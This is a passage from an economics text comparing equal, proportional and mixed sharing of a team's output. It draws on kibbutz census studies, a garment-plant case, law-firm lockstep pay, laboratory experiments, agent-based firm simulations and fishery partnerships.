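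Jandoc tested a three-player version of his game on 132 students at the University of Hawai'i. The players in each group had strengths of 20, 35 and 45 and divided a pot, usually $5, in proportion to strength. A randomly chosen player proposed an alliance that held a majority of the total strength, and the proposed members voted on it. If two players allied, the third was out of that game, and the stronger of the two could then take everything.

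Players who look ahead should keep all three in the alliance, since in any pair the weaker member risks getting nothing. In practice, the three stayed together in about 30% of the early paid games and about 40% of the later ones. When the weakest player proposed a pair with the player of strength 35 and the pair formed, the stronger partner took the whole pot 79% of the time. The weakest players seem to have learned from this, since the share of their proposals that included all three players rose from 41% in early games to 76% in later ones.

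The choice of partners fits the theory better. When players of strength 35 made the opening proposal, they proposed a pair with the weakest player 73% of the time and with the strongest only 7% of the time. But they had reason to avoid the strongest player both because he would have taken a larger share and because he could have eliminated them afterwards. Every session used proportional sharing, so the experiment can't show whether equal sharing would have led players to choose different partners.

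Higher stakes had no consistent effect on whether all three players stayed together. In some sessions the last game had a larger pot, and all three stayed together in nearly 70% of the $50 games but only about 30% of the $20 games.

A second experiment separates the effect of fearing a strong partner from the effect of that partner's agreed share. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) recruited 240 participants in Wuhan and put them in groups of four. One player had either 7 or 9 votes, and the other three had 4 each. An alliance with a majority of the votes won 48 units. In either case, the strong player needed one partner to win, and the three weak players could win together without the strong player.

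In some sessions, players agreed on an alliance and a division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed the alliance first and then voted on the division, which needed more than two thirds of the alliance's votes to pass. In a two-player alliance, a player with 7 of the 11 votes had just under two thirds, so she needed her partner's consent. A player with 9 of 13 votes could decide the division alone.

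When players settled the division in advance, having 9 votes instead of 7 made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning alliance. When they settled it later, the player with 9 votes was in the winning alliance less often than the player with 7, and earned less on average. Letting players announce beforehand how they meant to divide the prize did not solve this problem for the player with 9 votes, because her announcement was not binding.

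Ke and colleagues' result suggests that people may exclude a strong partner even when no rule gives her a large share, because they expect her to take one. A team can remove that fear by committing to equal or proportional sharing before it forms, provided the strong member can't change the rule later. But their experiment used a fixed prize, so it doesn't show how much the fear matters in a team that would produce less without her.

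### Settling the question for a given team

Whether equal sharing keeps a team together depends on how the team's payoff varies with total contribution. The team can estimate this roughly from past changes in membership. For example, if a partner who supplied a tenth of the total contribution left and output fell by about 15%, the output elasticity is about 1.5.

For f(X) = X^β, the equal-sharing test limits how concentrated contributions can be. The top k of n members may supply at most (k/n)^(1/β) of the total. For a given β, this limit depends only on the fraction k/n, so it is the same for teams of any size.

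| Output elasticity | Most that the top quarter may supply | Most that the top half may supply | Most that the top three quarters may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 56% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 3 | 63% | 79% | 91% |

In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the top quarter supplies 62.5%, so equal sharing works only if the elasticity is at least about 3. In the team of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the top three quarters supply 94%, and the elasticity would have to be at least about 4.5. Few teams are likely to have returns that strong. If the fourth member contributed 3.2 instead of 1, however, an elasticity of 1.5 would be enough.

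These limits assume that leavers can produce on the same terms as the team. If they can't, the team should replace f(X_B) with an estimate of what each group could earn, based on outside offers or the records of past leavers. Expulsion needs a separate estimate because those who stay keep the firm's name and clients. If the payoff is a fixed prize, the table doesn't apply, and the team should instead check which smaller groups of its members could still win.

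Members must also know enough to act on these figures. The strong member in the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2 only has to compare her share with what she could earn alone. The three strong members in the team of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have to know that the fourth contributes little and agree to exclude that member. A weak member may therefore avoid exclusion when records are poor, though a strong member can still leave.

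## Whether strong contributors leave equal-sharing teams in practice

In theory, an equal-sharing team loses its strongest members when they could earn more elsewhere and can leave freely. It may keep them if leaving is hard, if members contribute similar amounts, or if the team offers something they can't get outside. Researchers need separate evidence on who leaves and who joins, because a team can keep its current members and still fail to attract others like them.

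### Who left the kibbutzim

For most of the twentieth century, Israel's communities known as kibbutzim pooled their members' earnings and divided them equally. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim, with about 120,000 members. Members could leave for a city, where skilled people earned more than unskilled ones.

Early studies of kibbutzim found no sign that the ablest members were leaving. Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, describes one that followed a high-school class for seven years and found that leavers and stayers had done equally well on a talent test. Two others, which used teachers' ratings and members' self-ratings, also found no difference. All three appeared in 1982, when the kibbutzim were still prosperous.

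Abramitzky had better data, a sample of about 4% of Israel's population whose 1983 and 1995 census answers had been linked by the country's statistics bureau. Every kibbutz still shared income equally in those years. Of the 3,768 people in the sample who lived in a kibbutz in 1983, 986 had left by 1995.

He then looked more closely at 1,655 people aged 15 to 54, of whom 397 left. Of the leavers, 54% had at least a high-school diploma, compared with 48% of the stayers. Only 13% of leavers had low-skilled jobs, compared with 23% of stayers. These figures imply that about 15% of people in low-skilled jobs left, compared with 26% of everyone else. The raw gap by schooling is smaller, as about 26% of people with at least a high-school diploma left, compared with 22% of those without one.

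*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) reports a wider gap in a regression using the same censuses. A high-school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points and a high-skilled job raised it by more than 8, while a low-skilled job lowered it by more than 9. So skilled members left more often, as the theory predicts, but about three quarters of them stayed for all twelve years.

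Abramitzky (2009), in *The effect of redistribution on migration*, finds that people who left kibbutzim were more skilled than people who left other rural places. Educated people leave villages for cities in most countries, whatever the village's pay rule, but this difference makes equal sharing a more likely cause of skilled members' leaving than rural life alone. Kibbutz members were also less likely to move to a city than other rural Israelis, which suggests that something was holding them back.

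Schooling and occupation are rough measures of ability, and the evidence on the hidden ability they miss is less consistent. If the best people within each occupation left, they should have earned more in the city than city workers with similar records. The 2004 paper finds this for leavers from low-skilled occupations, but those from high-skilled occupations earned less than their city counterparts. A 2008 working paper, *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, finds hidden ability among the less educated leavers. Abramitzky's 2009 article reports higher wages for leavers in general. The evidence that equal sharing drove out engineers and managers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drove out the best of them.

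*Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, a review of Abramitzky's later book, accepts 1983 to 1995 as a suitable period to look for a brain drain but advises care in generalising from it. A debt crisis hit the kibbutzim in the middle of those years, and a technology boom raised urban wages for skilled workers towards the end.

### Common property as a tie

Members could legally leave a kibbutz, but leaving was expensive because the kibbutz owned their houses, and they had no savings of their own and could inherit nothing from parents who were also members. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that people who leave keep their brains, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". For many years, kibbutzim also discouraged higher education. When they began to allow it, they favoured subjects they could use, such as agronomy, over those that would help a member find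 work elsewhere, such as law.

In Abramitzky's 2007 model of the kibbutz, common property makes equal sharing possible. Suppose half of the members will turn out to be able to earn 100 outside and the other half 60, but nobody knows at the start which half she will be in. If the kibbutz has only its members' earnings to divide, everyone gets 80 and the able half leaves. If the common property provides another 20 per member, everyone gets 100 and the able members have no reason to leave.

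In this model, full equality lasts only if each member's share of the property is worth at least half the difference between the two wages. If that share is worth 12, an equal split gives each member 92, which is too little to keep the able members. The kibbutz can still keep them by paying them 100 and everyone else 84, a gap of 16 compared with 40 outside.

A kibbutz's total income is the sum of its members' earnings, so returns are constant and teamwork produces no gain that could keep a strong member. The kibbutz's shared property gives her a reason to stay, because she can use it only while she is a member. A poorer kibbutz should therefore lose more people and abandon equal sharing sooner.

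Abramitzky used the debt crisis to test this. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, when high inflation made loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government stopped the inflation and raised interest rates, and some kibbutzim ended up with far larger debts than others, partly because of when they had borrowed. Until then, the kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts and kept living standards similar. New regulations ended the guarantees, so each had to live on its own wealth.

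The data cover 184 kibbutzim, classified by how equally each paid its members after the reforms of the late 1990s. The table gives the predicted chance of each pay rule for a kibbutz with average wealth and for one that is one standard deviation richer.

| Pay rule after the reforms | Average wealth | One standard deviation richer |
|---|---|---|
| Full equal sharing | 13.6% | 25.8% |
| Differential pay only at the margin | 10.1% | 14.9% |
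| Sharing with differential pay | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| "Safety net" (mostly own earnings) | 56.8% | 35.6% |

When all kibbutzim still shared equally, members of wealthier ones were also less likely to leave. A credit rating one unit better was associated with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after controlling for group size, members' ages and other differences. Support for socialist parties had no clear link with exit, but it was associated with greater equality. Wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in pay rules, and ideology alone explained 6%. Most of the variation had other causes, or the measures were too rough to capture it.

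Abramitzky treats the differences in wealth after the crisis as largely a matter of luck, and the timing of loans supports him. But luck was not the only cause, and a badly run kibbutz may have both borrowed unwisely and driven good people away. The credit rating also took account of debt per member, which rises whenever somebody leaves, so some of the link between poor ratings and exit could be due to exits worsening the ratings.

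There is also a simpler explanation for the link. The crisis lowered living standards, and people leave poor places under any pay rule. In the model, however, a loss of wealth drives out skilled members in particular. To test this prediction, Abramitzky would have needed to know whether skilled people made up more of the leavers in the poorer kibbutzim, but the statistics bureau withheld the name of each person's kibbutz for confidentiality. His results show that skilled members left more often and that poorer kibbutzim lost more members, but not that the poorer kibbutzim lost skilled members disproportionately.

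### Who joined

Low earners should find equal sharing attractive, and the census data support this. Of 16,789 people in the sample who lived outside the kibbutzim in 1983 and reported earnings, 90 had joined a kibbutz by 1995. They had earned about 20% less than those who didn't join, an average of 25,877 shekels compared with 32,120. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* finds that the gap was widest among the more educated.

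The ninety entrants are a small sample, and the kibbutzim had selected them. From the mid-1980s a central organisation screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill. Applicants also had to live in the kibbutz for a trial period before members voted on them. Probably because of this screening, less educated people were no more likely to join than others. Those who joined differed from others in things that officials could not easily see or tended to overlook, such as past wages and the size of their apartments.

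The people who applied were therefore probably weaker earners than the people who got in. But low earnings don't prove that someone joined for the subsidy, because a person who cares little about money may earn less in a city and also like communal life. She would be a good recruit if she worked hard, but past wages can't distinguish her from someone who joined to live off others.

Screening explains how equal sharing lasted so long without attracting many weak members. The founders were young and much alike, and later growth came mainly from children born in the kibbutz. In both cases people entered before anyone knew how much they would be able to earn. The kibbutz's problem is therefore keeping the children who turn out to be able.

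### The move to differential pay

From 1998, many kibbutzim let members keep part of what they earned. A Cato Institute research brief describes the change as a fall in the kibbutz's internal tax on earnings from 100% to between 20% and 50%. If the kibbutz divides the tax equally, this is mixed sharing with a weight of 0.5 to 0.8 on the proportional part. According to Abramitzky's 2004 paper, 39 of the 268 kibbutzim were still fully equal in 2003, and only three had given up equality altogether.

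If equal pay had been driving able people out, exit should have fallen after the reforms. Abramitzky expected this in 2007 but had only anecdotes and official reports as evidence. In one anecdotal case, reported in The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes — and Kids Come Back*, the share of members under 50 at kibbutz Hatzor rose from 7% in 2004 to 35% after the kibbutz made each household financially independent. At Ga'ash, a kibbutz close to a vote on ending pooled salaries, a member told the Jewish news agency JTA that people who wanted to achieve more than a certain amount had to look elsewhere.

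Hatzor's recovery is limited evidence on whether strong contributors leave, because it concerns people joining and returning, and their age doesn't show their ability. The pay reforms may also not be what drew them. The government, the banks and the kibbutzim signed the last of three debt agreements in 1999, just as the reforms were spreading, so a young family may have come back because the kibbutz was solvent again, or because it wanted a house in the country.

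A more careful study, Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), compared students whose kibbutz changed its pay rules early with students whose kibbutz changed them later. The early group invested more in their high-school education and, in the long run, in further study. The comparison controls for changes that affected all kibbutzim at once, such as the technology boom.

The result bears indirectly on exit. A student certain to leave for the city would have earned city wages under either rule, so the reform gave her no new reason to study. Since schooling did respond, many students must have thought they might stay. The reform also makes later comparisons harder. If early reformers end up with more graduates, part of the reason may be that they produced more rather than kept more.

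### A garment factory where the fastest workers joined first

The clearest evidence against the prediction comes from a garment plant that Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) studied in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*. The plant moved from individual to team production over three years. Under individual production, each worker earned a piece rate, a fixed payment for each item she completed. Under team production, the plant paid a piece rate for the team's joint output, and the members split it equally.

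High-productivity workers tended to join the teams first, even though they had the most to lose from giving up individual pay. Many of them earned less as a result.

Teams raised productivity by 14% on average, which made up for some of what fast workers lost by sharing pay equally. Suppose five workers each produce 100 units and a sixth produces 130. Their average is 105, and if working as a team raises it by 14%, each is paid for about 120 units at the same piece rate. The five slower workers gain 20% and the fast one loses 8%. In general, a worker comes out ahead only if she was less than 14% faster than her team's average.

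Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the fast workers who took a pay cut gained something other than money from teamwork. They may have liked the company or the greater variety of tasks. The individual system could not offer this benefit, which serves the same purpose as common property in a kibbutz. The theory still holds if a member's payoff includes such benefits, but it then predicts less, because nobody can tell from wages alone who will want to leave.

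The team may also have used skills that were wasted in individual work. Productivity rose most in the earliest teams, and the gain shrank as more of the plant's workers joined teams, which is consistent with the people who were good at working together volunteering first. The 14% is therefore an average over teams of very different quality. A fast worker who joined late, when the gain was smaller, would have given up more pay than one who joined early.

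Among teams with the same average ability, those whose members differed more in ability also produced more. In a later chapter, *Diversity and productivity in production teams*, Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2012) argue that differences in ability help when members learn from one another and collaborate. A fast worker can show slower colleagues a better method, which raises output by more than her own sewing does. She may also be able to bargain for a quicker pace. She has the best options outside the team, so her colleagues have reason to speed up if she threatens to leave.

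Neither effect appears in models where output depends only on the sum of contributions. In the team of 5, 5, 5 and 1, for example, the strong members would no longer gain by expelling the weak member if they could teach him to contribute 3.2.

The plant is a better test than the kibbutz in one respect, because piece-rate records show each worker's output before she joined a team. Leaving was also much easier for a garment worker, who didn't lose her house if she quit. But the sums at stake were probably smaller, so a worker's willingness to give up 8% of her pay for more pleasant work is weak evidence of what an engineer would do if she could double her income by moving to the city.

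The order of joining could have other explanations too. The plant was converting to teams in any case, so a fast worker may have volunteered early to choose her partners or to learn the new system before others. Some may also have overestimated what they would earn in a team. A better test of stability is whether the fast workers stayed after seeing their first few months of team pay.

### Law partnerships

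Partners in a large law firm can leave more easily than either group, and they take more with them. Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Incentive Contracts for Teams*, list law firms, along with accounting and medical practices, as partnerships that divide their net revenue among the members. Some law firms divide it by seniority, a rule lawyers call "lockstep", so a partner's share depends only on how long she has been a partner. Others use performance-based division, so her share depends on the work she does and the clients she brings in.

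Lockstep pay is equal sharing over a career instead of in each year. Suppose a partner's career has three stages of equal length, and the firm pays her 1, 2 and 3 in turn. If she is an average partner, she could earn 2 at every stage in another firm. She earns 1 less than that in the first stage, but afterwards she has 5 still to come and would get only 4 elsewhere, so she stays. Her low early pay works like the property that a kibbutz member gives up when joining, since she makes up the loss only if she stays.

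Suppose a star partner has proved her ability by the end of the first stage, and other firms offer her 2.7 for each of the remaining two stages. She would earn 5.4 by leaving and 5 by staying, so she leaves. If she waits until the last stage, she would earn 3 by staying and 2.7 by leaving, so she stays. Lockstep firms should therefore lose their best partners in mid-career, and a study that counts departures at all ages together could miss this pattern.

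A partner's main asset is her clients, and the firm can't keep them the way a kibbutz keeps its houses. Professional rules in the United States generally don't let firms forbid a departing partner to compete, and clients may follow her. The firm still has its name and its specialists in other fields, which are worth more to a partner whose work depends on colleagues than to one whose clients would hire her anywhere.

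Some well-known law firms have changed their lockstep rule, which pays partners by seniority. Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York firm long associated with lockstep, lost a leading deal lawyer to a rival in 2016 and loosened its rule in 2021. The sequence fits the theory, but it is one firm, and rivals were also recruiting from firms that already paid by performance. Partners also leave over management, conflicts between clients and the future of their speciality. To blame lockstep, one would have to show that lockstep firms lose more of their best partners than firms that pay by performance do when both face the same outside offers.

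Departure rates also leave out strong contributors who never join. A strict lockstep firm can't offer a star from another firm more than its own partners of the same seniority receive, so she may stay where she is. Equal-sharing partners also have a reason to admit only people who raise average profit, so their members may differ less in how much they contribute from the start than those of other firms. A low departure rate could then reflect careful selection rather than stars' willingness to subsidise other partners.

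### What data would settle the matter

Kibbutzim offer the best chance of finding out whether equal pay drives skilled members to leave, because they changed their pay rules at different times and their members' schooling and later wages are on record. A researcher who knew which kibbutz each person lived in could compare the exit rates of skilled and unskilled members before and after each reform, with kibbutzim that had not yet reformed as a control group. If equal pay caused skilled members to leave, the gap between the two rates should start to shrink when the pay rule changes, rather than earlier, when a debt agreement takes effect.

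The 4% census sample is too small to show whether a reform narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled exit rates. Suppose about 24% of members leave over the period, and a reform cuts the gap from 8 percentage points to 4. With equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people before and after the reform, a study would need about 14,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if people in the same kibbutz tend to leave together. Abramitzky's detailed sample had 1,655. Records for the whole kibbutz population would cover enough people.

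Kibbutzim did not choose their reform dates at random, however. A kibbutz that was already losing its engineers had more reason to reform, so a researcher would have to check that exit rates followed the same trend in early and late reformers before the reforms began. Studying who joins would require records of both accepted and rejected applicants, including their earnings before they applied.

For law firms, the equivalent evidence would be a record of each partner's clients, pay and outside offers, including those she turned down. A factory could go further by running an experiment in which it measures each worker's output under individual pay, randomly assigns teams to equal or proportional sharing, and lets workers transfer after a few months. If the fastest workers left equal-sharing teams more often than proportional ones, the pay rule would be the reason.

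## How each rule changes what members contribute

A team can keep all its members and still produce little if they contribute less than they could. In 1966 Sen identified the mix of equal and proportional sharing that gives identical members the right incentive. That mix depends on how much extra effort adds to the joint payoff, so it differs greatly between a crowded fishing ground and a team with increasing returns.

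### The efficient mix

Suppose n identical members each bear the cost of their own contributions. Under mixed sharing, one more unit from any of them raises her pay by

f′(X)/n + γ·(1 − 1/n)·f(X)/X.

The first term is her equal slice of the output that the unit adds. The second is what she gains because her share of the whole payoff grows. The team as a whole gains f′(X), so her incentive is right when her own gain is also f′(X). Setting the two equal gives

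γ = X·f′(X)/f(X),

which is the output elasticity. The number of members drops out.

For example, suppose four members produce an output of 8√X from a total contribution of X, and each unit costs its contributor 1. The output elasticity is one half.

| Rule | Total contribution | Output | Output less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Even mix | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Proportional sharing | 49 | 56 | 7 |

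Under equal sharing, members put in too little effort because each receives only a quarter of what she adds. Under proportional sharing, they put in too much because part of what each member gains comes out of her colleagues' shares. This team loses the same amount under either rule, and the loss grows with team size. With ten members, either rule would leave only 3.0 after costs.

At the efficient weight, a member who contributes more leaves her colleagues' total pay unchanged, so she receives everything the team gains from her last unit of contribution and bears its whole cost. In a team of identical members, sabotage becomes profitable above this weight.

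Moene proves in *Lecture notes on economic institutions compared* that, at the efficient weight, members put in the right amount of effort however much they care about one another's welfare. Such concern normally changes how hard members work, but at this weight an extra unit of work neither helps nor harms their colleagues.

Moene also allows for inputs that the team buys. The efficient proportional weight is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, divided by the fraction of revenue left after paying for those inputs. Suppose a farming cooperative has an elasticity of 0.45 for labour, 0.40 for purchased inputs and 0.15 for its land. If it buys the efficient amount of inputs, 60% of revenue is left to divide, so the proportional weight should be 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If land did not matter and the labour elasticity were 0.60, the weight would be 1. Sharing part of the income equally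 is efficient because the members crowd one another on land they own together.

With increasing returns, the elasticity of output with respect to effort is above 1, so even purely proportional sharing leads to too little effort. For f(X) = X^1.5 and four identical members, each member receives 75% of what her last unit of effort adds to output under proportional sharing, 50% under an even mix of the two rules, and 25% under equal sharing. As the team grows, these figures approach 67%, 33% and zero.

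A weight of 1.5 would correct the incentive. The team would pay each member 1.5 times her proportional share and charge everyone the same fee to cover the excess. But in the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the strong member would get 52 and the three weak members 4 each, or 12 in total. The weak members could make 14.7 without her, so they would leave. A team with increasing returns may therefore not be able to have both efficient effort and a division in the core.

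### When members differ

Sen's formula works when members are identical because the same weight gives everyone the right incentive. Members who differ need different weights. Suppose output is 8√X and the efficient contributions are 10 for one strong member and 2 for each of three weak members. The efficient weight on proportional sharing is then 0.67 for the strong member and 0.46 for each weak member. Under an even mix of the two rules, the strong member contributes too little and the weak members too much.

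Beviá and Corchón prove that this problem is general when a team chooses its sharing rule without knowing its members' preferences. Their theorem covers every rule that bases a member's pay only on her own contribution and the total, as equal, proportional and mixed sharing do. It also covers every rule that pays nothing to someone who contributes nothing. Such a rule can lead to efficient contributions whatever the members' preferences are only if output has constant returns. In that case proportional sharing is efficient, but the members gain nothing by working together.

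They also find the one rule that would work for differing members if it treats everyone alike. When a member contributes, her pay must rise by exactly as much as the team's output. For three members with contributions a, b and c, the rule pays the first

f(a + b + c) − 2f(b + c) + f(b) + f(c).

Suppose f(X) = 20X − X² and the three members contribute 3, 2 and 1. Output is 84, and the rule pays them 37, 26 and 21. If the third member contributed nothing, output would be 75 and the rule would still have to pay her 12. Her contribution therefore raises both the team's output and her pay by 9.

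This incremental rule exists only when output is a polynomial whose degree is below the number of members, so a team that produces √X can't use it. Beviá and Corchón also could not rule out negative payments in general.

The theorem shows that ordinary rules miss the efficient outcome, but not by how much. In the team that produces 8√X, suppose a contribution of x costs the strong member x²/20 and each weak member x²/4. The efficient contributions of 10, 2, 2 and 2 give the team 24 after costs. Under an even mix of equal and proportional sharing, the strong member contributes 8.6 and each weak member 2.2, which gives 23.9. Proportional sharing alone gives 22.2 and equal sharing 18.9. Choosing roughly the right weight matters far more here than the small loss that no weight can avoid.

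All these calculations assume that one member's work can replace another's. In many projects it can't, as when a film needs both a writer and a camera operator. *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (Ray, Baland and Dagnelie, 2007) studies teams whose members agree on fixed shares before they start work. If members' efforts are poor enough substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of two or less), equal shares produce a higher total payoff than any other fixed shares. This supports equal sharing over a fixed split such as 50, 30 and 20, but it does not show that equal sharing is better than paying people for what they contribute, which is possible only if the team can measure contributions.

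### Free-riding as the team grows

Axtell's 2002 model shows how quickly free-riding worsens as a team grows when returns are increasing. Output is X², and each member splits an endowment of 1 between the team and herself. As in Peterson's version, θ is the weight she puts on pay rather than on what she keeps.

If a member of a team of n equals contributes 1% more, her pay rises by m per cent, where

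m = [2 + γ·(n − 1)]/n.

She then contributes θm/(θm + 1 − θ). The efficient contribution is the one she would choose if m were 2, since a 1% rise in everyone's contribution raises everyone's pay by 2%. With θ = 0.5, the contributions are:

| Members | Efficient | Proportional | Even mix | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

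Under equal sharing, ten members contribute 1.67 in total, and a hundred contribute only 1.96. The total stays below 2 however many people join, so adding members to a large team mostly splits nearly the same output into smaller shares. With 21 or more members, everyone would be better off working alone.

Equal sharing breaks up this team by reducing what its members contribute, which is a different reason from the one that drives strong members out. These members are identical and nobody subsidises anyone, so if contributions were fixed, equal sharing would keep a team of any size together. Sharing part of the payoff proportionally prevents the breakup. When half is shared equally and half proportionally, each person's contribution levels off at about a third of her endowment, and everyone gains whenever the team grows.

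### Do contributions settle?

Equal sharing can also keep contributions from settling down. In the same model, a member whose colleagues contribute Y in total does best to contribute

[2θ − (1 − θ)·Y]/(1 + θ).

For every extra unit from her colleagues, she therefore cuts her own contribution by (1 − θ)/(1 + θ). By the test for identical members, this response times n − 1 must be less than 1 for contributions to settle, which gives

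n < 2/(1 − θ).

With θ = 0.5, the limit is four members. Disturbances fade in a team of three, persist at the same size in a team of four and grow in a team of five. With θ = 0.9, the limit is twenty. Axtell (2017), in *Firm Dynamics and Labor Flows via Heterogeneous Agents*, works through a similar case with θ = 0.7 and output of X + X². With six members, each swing is about 10% smaller than the last, and with seven it is about 8% larger.

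When output is X², equal-sharing members are best off at a team size of 2/(1 − θ), which is also the stability limit. A team that grows until its members can gain no more therefore ends up at that limit. In Axtell's numerical examples, the best size is close to the limit and sometimes beyond it.

Under purely proportional sharing, members of a large team hardly adjust their contributions in response to one another's, so contributions settle at any team size. Axtell's 2002 paper states that every mixed rule has a maximum stable size, but this seems too strong. With output of X² and θ = 0.5, the limit is six members when γ, the weight on proportional sharing, is 0.2, but there is no limit once γ reaches one third.

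The limit assumes that everyone adjusts at once. If a random 4% of members adjust each month instead, as in Axtell's simulations, and θ = 0.5, disturbances fade on average in equal-sharing teams of fewer than about 148 members, rather than fewer than four. Members of real teams rarely all reconsider their effort on the same day, so the formula greatly overstates how easily equal sharing leads to endless swings.

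### Firms that grow and decline

In Axtell's simulations, people can also change teams. One of his examples begins with four people with θ values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They share output equally and produce 6.7. Two people with θ = 0.75 join, one after the other. The original members work less each time, but output rises to 10.1 and everybody is better off.

Then a seventh person joins, with θ = 0.55, and contributes nothing. Output stays the same, but the team now divides it seven ways. The hardest worker, with θ = 0.9, can do better alone and leaves, and output falls to 7.5. This makes leaving worthwhile for the next hardest worker, whose departure reduces output to 5.8. The next two are indifferent between staying and leaving. The team has lost more than 40% of its output since the free-rider joined, mostly through the departures that followed.

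Axtell (2016), in *120 Million Agents Self-Organize into 6 Million Firms*, runs this process with as many simulated people as the American private sector has workers. Everyone starts alone, and all firms divide their output equally among their members. Each month, 4% of people consider staying at their present firm, joining the firm of one of two to six acquaintances, or starting a new one, and choose the option with the highest utility.

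Successful firms attract people who work less hard than the existing members. As free-riding spreads, the most productive members leave and the firm declines. Although the population of firms keeps changing, the overall pattern settles at about 6 million firms averaging 20 workers each. Slightly more than 3 million people change jobs each month, close to the American figure. Firms last about 14 or 15 years on average.

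The match with American data is weak evidence that real firms lose their best workers because they share equally. Axtell chose the model's parameters to fit the data, and he reports in his original 1999 paper that other pay rules also produce a few very large firms and many small ones. The distribution of firm sizes therefore can't show which rule firms use.

The decline also depends on open entry. Nobody in the example can turn the seventh person away, although all six members lose when she joins. Equal-sharing partners in Farrell and Scotchmer's model would refuse her. A real partnership is closer to their model if it votes on new members and can tell in advance who will work hard.

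Hidden effort can also make teams more stable. Tumennasan (2011), in *Do Contracts Help*, considers people who work in pairs on something both can enjoy in full, such as a joint paper that counts as a whole publication for each author. If three equally able people can make binding promises about effort, the one left out can always offer to work slightly harder than one member of the pair, so no pair lasts. If nobody can verify effort, such offers aren't credible, and a pair stays together.

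Tumennasan's result requires that members make no side payments to one another. It implies that a team that starts measuring effort may get more work from its members but also make it easier for outsiders to bid for their places.

### Experiments and medical groups

In *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts*, Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2009) had students at the University of Arizona play 80 rounds of a contest between teams, changing only the sharing rule. In the first experiment, 96 students formed teams of three and five. Each player received 40 points a round and decided how many to contribute. Every point contributed returned half a point to each team member, including the contributor, and improved the team's chance of winning a 150-point prize. Half the students played in teams that divided the prize equally, and half in teams that divided it in proportion to contributions.

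In the second experiment, 108 other students played in contests between three teams of three, with 50 points each and a prize of 180. The table compares average contributions with the Nash equilibrium for selfish players.

| Team | Equal: predicted | Equal: actual | Proportional: predicted | Proportional: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, against five | 7.8 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Five members, against three | 2.8 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
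| Three members, against two other teams | 7.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 32.7 |

Proportional sharing raised contributions in every case, as the theory predicts, but the increase was only about a third to a half of what was predicted. Most of the error was in the predictions for equal sharing, under which people contributed at least twice as much as selfish players would. Kugler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport that found the same pattern with two teams of four.

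Practice did not remove the difference. Contributions under equal sharing showed no clear trend in the first experiment. In the second, they fell slowly, but at that rate they would have taken several hundred rounds to reach the prediction. The computer formed new teams at random every round, so players could not have been trying to build a reputation with particular teammates.

Higher contributions under proportional sharing clearly raised average earnings in only one of the two experiments. In the first, average earnings were 15% higher than under equal sharing in the small teams and 28% higher in the large ones, though they also varied more between players. In the second, the difference was less than 2% and not statistically significant. The statistical tests treat the players as independent, although each experiment had only three separate groups of students under each rule.

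Similarly, Gaynor and Gertler found that physicians who shared more revenue worked less, although physicians choose their groups, and some who want shorter hours may prefer one that shares more. A physician who treats her own patients roughly doubles her revenue by working twice as long, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to hours is close to 1, and pay under Sen's formula should be nearly proportional. Revenue sharing in such a group mainly insures members' incomes, but it reduces their effort.

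The garment factory gives less help here, because its workers moved to teams and to equal pay at the same time.

### How equal sharing can prevent over-fishing

In a fishery, extra effort can be harmful because part of what a boat catches by fishing longer would otherwise have gone to other boats. Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008), in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, argue that equal sharing can correct this. Fishers form several partnerships that compete for the catch. Each partnership divides its revenue equally, but members pay their own costs, so they are tempted to free-ride by fishing less, which offsets the temptation to over-fish.

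Their numerical example has twelve producers with a cost of 3 per unit of effort. In a fishery, each unit of effort would bring in a catch worth 19 − X, where X is the fleet's total effort.

| Number of partnerships | Total effort | Value of catch less cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 56 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 54 |
| 12 (every boat alone) | 14.8 | 18 |

If all twelve boats share equally, nobody fishes, because a unit of effort costs 3 and earns the boat that supplies it at most 19/12, or about 1.6. If every boat works alone, overfishing wastes most of what the fishery could earn. Dividing the boats into four partnerships of three gives the efficient result.

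Dividing N fishers into k partnerships gives the same total effort as mixed sharing across the whole fleet with a weight of (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is Sen's formula in another form. For four partnerships among twelve boats, the weight is 3/11, or 0.27, which equals the output elasticity at the efficient level of effort. Partnerships are more practical than a mixed rule because each one collects its own catch, so nobody has to measure how hard each member works.

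In Japan, 147 fishing groups pooled their income in 1988. Heintzelman and colleagues draw on Platteau and Seki's interviews with glass shrimp skippers, whose main reason for pooling was to avoid crowding at the best spots. None of them mentioned steadier incomes. This supports the view that groups pool to reduce crowding rather than to insure against unsteady incomes, but the skippers' motives don't show that pooling brought effort close to the efficient level. Heintzelman and colleagues also predict that effort rises with the number of partnerships, and they cite a 2007 experiment by Schott and others in support.

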